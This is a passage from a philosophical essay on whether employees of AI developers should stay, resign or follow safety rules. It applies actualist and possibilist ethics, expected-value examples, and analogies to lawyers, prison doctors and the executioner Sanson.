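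Jackson and Pargetter think he ought to decline. As actualists, they judge an option by what would actually happen if the person took it. Possibilists think he ought to accept, since accepting is part of the best course open to him and only his own laziness stops him from finishing it. They have a point, because otherwise people could escape their duties by being lazy.

The engineer's problem is different in that the waiver would be her managers' doing. If she can't prevent it, she has to predict it, and a possibilist can agree. Let $q$ be the chance of a waiver, and suppose that staying is worth 0 if the company skips the test. On Sam's ranking, staying is then worth $100(1-q)$ on average and leaving is worth 50, so she should stay only if a waiver is less likely than not. (Unlike the definition of a conditional duty, this calculation depends on the size of the scores and not just their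 order.)

She might plan to stay for now and resign if the waiver comes. Suppose that resigning then is worth 40, a little less than leaving today, because she will have helped the project along in the meantime. If she is certain to go through with it, staying is worth

$$100(1-q) + 40q,$$

which is more than 50 as long as $q$ is below about 83 per cent. The option of leaving later therefore makes it reasonable to work at a company she doesn't much trust.

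But now she is in Professor Procrastinate's position. She may not resign in the middle of a launch, with her colleagues depending on her and her shares about to vest. Let $r$ be the chance that she will. If a waiver is 70 per cent likely, staying is worth $30 + 28r$, and she should stay only if $r$ is above about 71 per cent. A possibilist would say that she ought to stay, because she *could* resign then. That seems like bad advice for someone who has good reason to doubt that she would.

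These numbers are all invented, but employees have some evidence about the chances. Coxon told Mills that companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners", which was a prediction rather than a report. MPR News notes that Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". It later planned a six-week delay to new models. But in 2025 it had narrowed its security standard days before having to meet it.

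An employee's equity may be the best clue to whether she would leave when it mattered. In the comments on Carlsmith's announcement, *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, one reader argues that staff are more credible to the public if they have no financial stake in the company. The reader also thinks a stake can help inside the company, because an employee can then tell colleagues that the right decision will cost her money too. Both points seem right, but an employee who keeps her shares so she can make that argument should ask whether she would still make it just before they vest.

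A company can also resemble the professor. If a developer argues that it ought to build because its rivals would be less careful, it has to be right about its own future care as well as theirs. If it expects to cut corners once it falls behind, the argument fails on actualist grounds. Possibilists would add that the developer can't use its own expected haste as an excuse.

### When careful work keeps the project going

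In both rankings, following the rules is the best thing an employee can do if she stays. The definition doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a gang requires its lookout to check for police patrols before each robbery. A lookout who should have left but hasn't does more harm by checking than by not checking. If he stays, the best outcomes are those in which he breaks the rule, so he doesn't have even a conditional duty to follow it.

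Some of an AI developer's rules could be like the lookout's. If the project is wrong, a rule against telling a regulator about it mainly helps the wrong continue. The test for whether a model helps with biological weapons is different, because it protects strangers who had no say in the project. Some secrecy rules, such as one covering the technique behind Astra, also protect strangers.

The harder cases are rules that both protect people outside the project and make the project look more acceptable. The safety reports that Robinson oversaw told outsiders about the dangers of OpenAI's models, but they may also have made each launch look more responsible than he now thinks it was. Doctors face a similar problem with executions. A doctor at a lethal injection might spare the prisoner pain but also make the killing look like medicine. The American Medical Association's code of ethics forbids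 doctors to take part.

The code tells doctors to stay away rather than attend and do the job badly, and the same seems right for AI staff. If an employee's careful work supports a project she thinks is wrong, she has a reason to stop doing the work, but hardly ever a reason to do it carelessly. A careless report would support the project just as well until someone found the mistakes, and would hide the dangers in the meantime. Lena could account for the support her work gives the project by lowering her score for staying and following the rules from 60 to 20. This would strengthen her case for leaving, but the conditional duty would still hold because 20 is more than 0.

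An employee who objects to the company because it gambles with people's lives can't consistently skip a test in the hope of causing a small disaster that frightens governments into stopping the industry. She would be risking strangers' lives on a guess about politics. Coxon thinks "warning shots" like the attack on Hugging Face have made agreements between American companies more feasible, but he doesn't suggest that anyone should cause one.

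David Luban's *Lawyers and Justice* (1988) helps separate the rules that depend on the project from those that don't. Luban asked when a lawyer may do something for a client that would otherwise be wrong, such as humiliating a truthful witness. In his view, a lawyer who says the act was part of her job must also show that a duty of her role requires it, that the role needs that duty, that the legal system needs the role, and that the system does enough good to justify itself. This defense can excuse only small wrongs if the system does only a little good.

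The duties of an AI employee's post can justify what she does on a given day only if the post and the company are themselves justified. If the company shouldn't be building the system, her job doesn't excuse her for making the model more powerful or keeping quiet about its dangers. Any duty that came from her role or from a commitment to her colleagues is also in doubt. But she never needed an excuse for withholding approval from an untested model, because her reason was the danger to other people, and that reason holds even if the company shouldn't exist.

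In "Professional Detachment: The Executioner of Paris" (1995), Arthur Applbaum uses an extreme case to test whether a person's job can justify what they do in it. Charles-Henri Sanson was an executioner under Louis XVI, executed the king for the Revolution, and kept working through the Terror. Applbaum has him defend himself by appeal to his professional role, much as a lawyer might. Applbaum isn't persuaded, because Sanson is still killing people even if he describes his work as carrying out sentences, and he still needs to justify the killing.

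Sanson also tried to carry out executions well. In 1792 he warned the government that beheadings by sword could go badly wrong, especially when there were several people to execute, and France adopted the guillotine that year. If he was going to behead someone, he plainly had to use the method that hurt less, but it didn't follow that he should behead anyone. The guillotine made each death gentler, but it also let him execute far more people in a day, which made the Terror's mass executions easier.

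How closely an AI employee resembles Sanson depends on her job. For most of his career Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage that gives a model its basic abilities, so he was directly making models more capable. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, he moved to safety research a week before he resigned, but this didn't relieve his "feeling of impending doom". An engineer who only decides whether a model has passed its tests resembles the executioner much less, though she too makes releases possible. Carlsmith's work on Claude's character is somewhere in between, since a better character makes Claude both safer and a better product. If he is wrong about Anthropic, he can't defend that work by saying somebody would have done it anyway, but he might be able to defend it by showing that the model is less dangerous because he did it.
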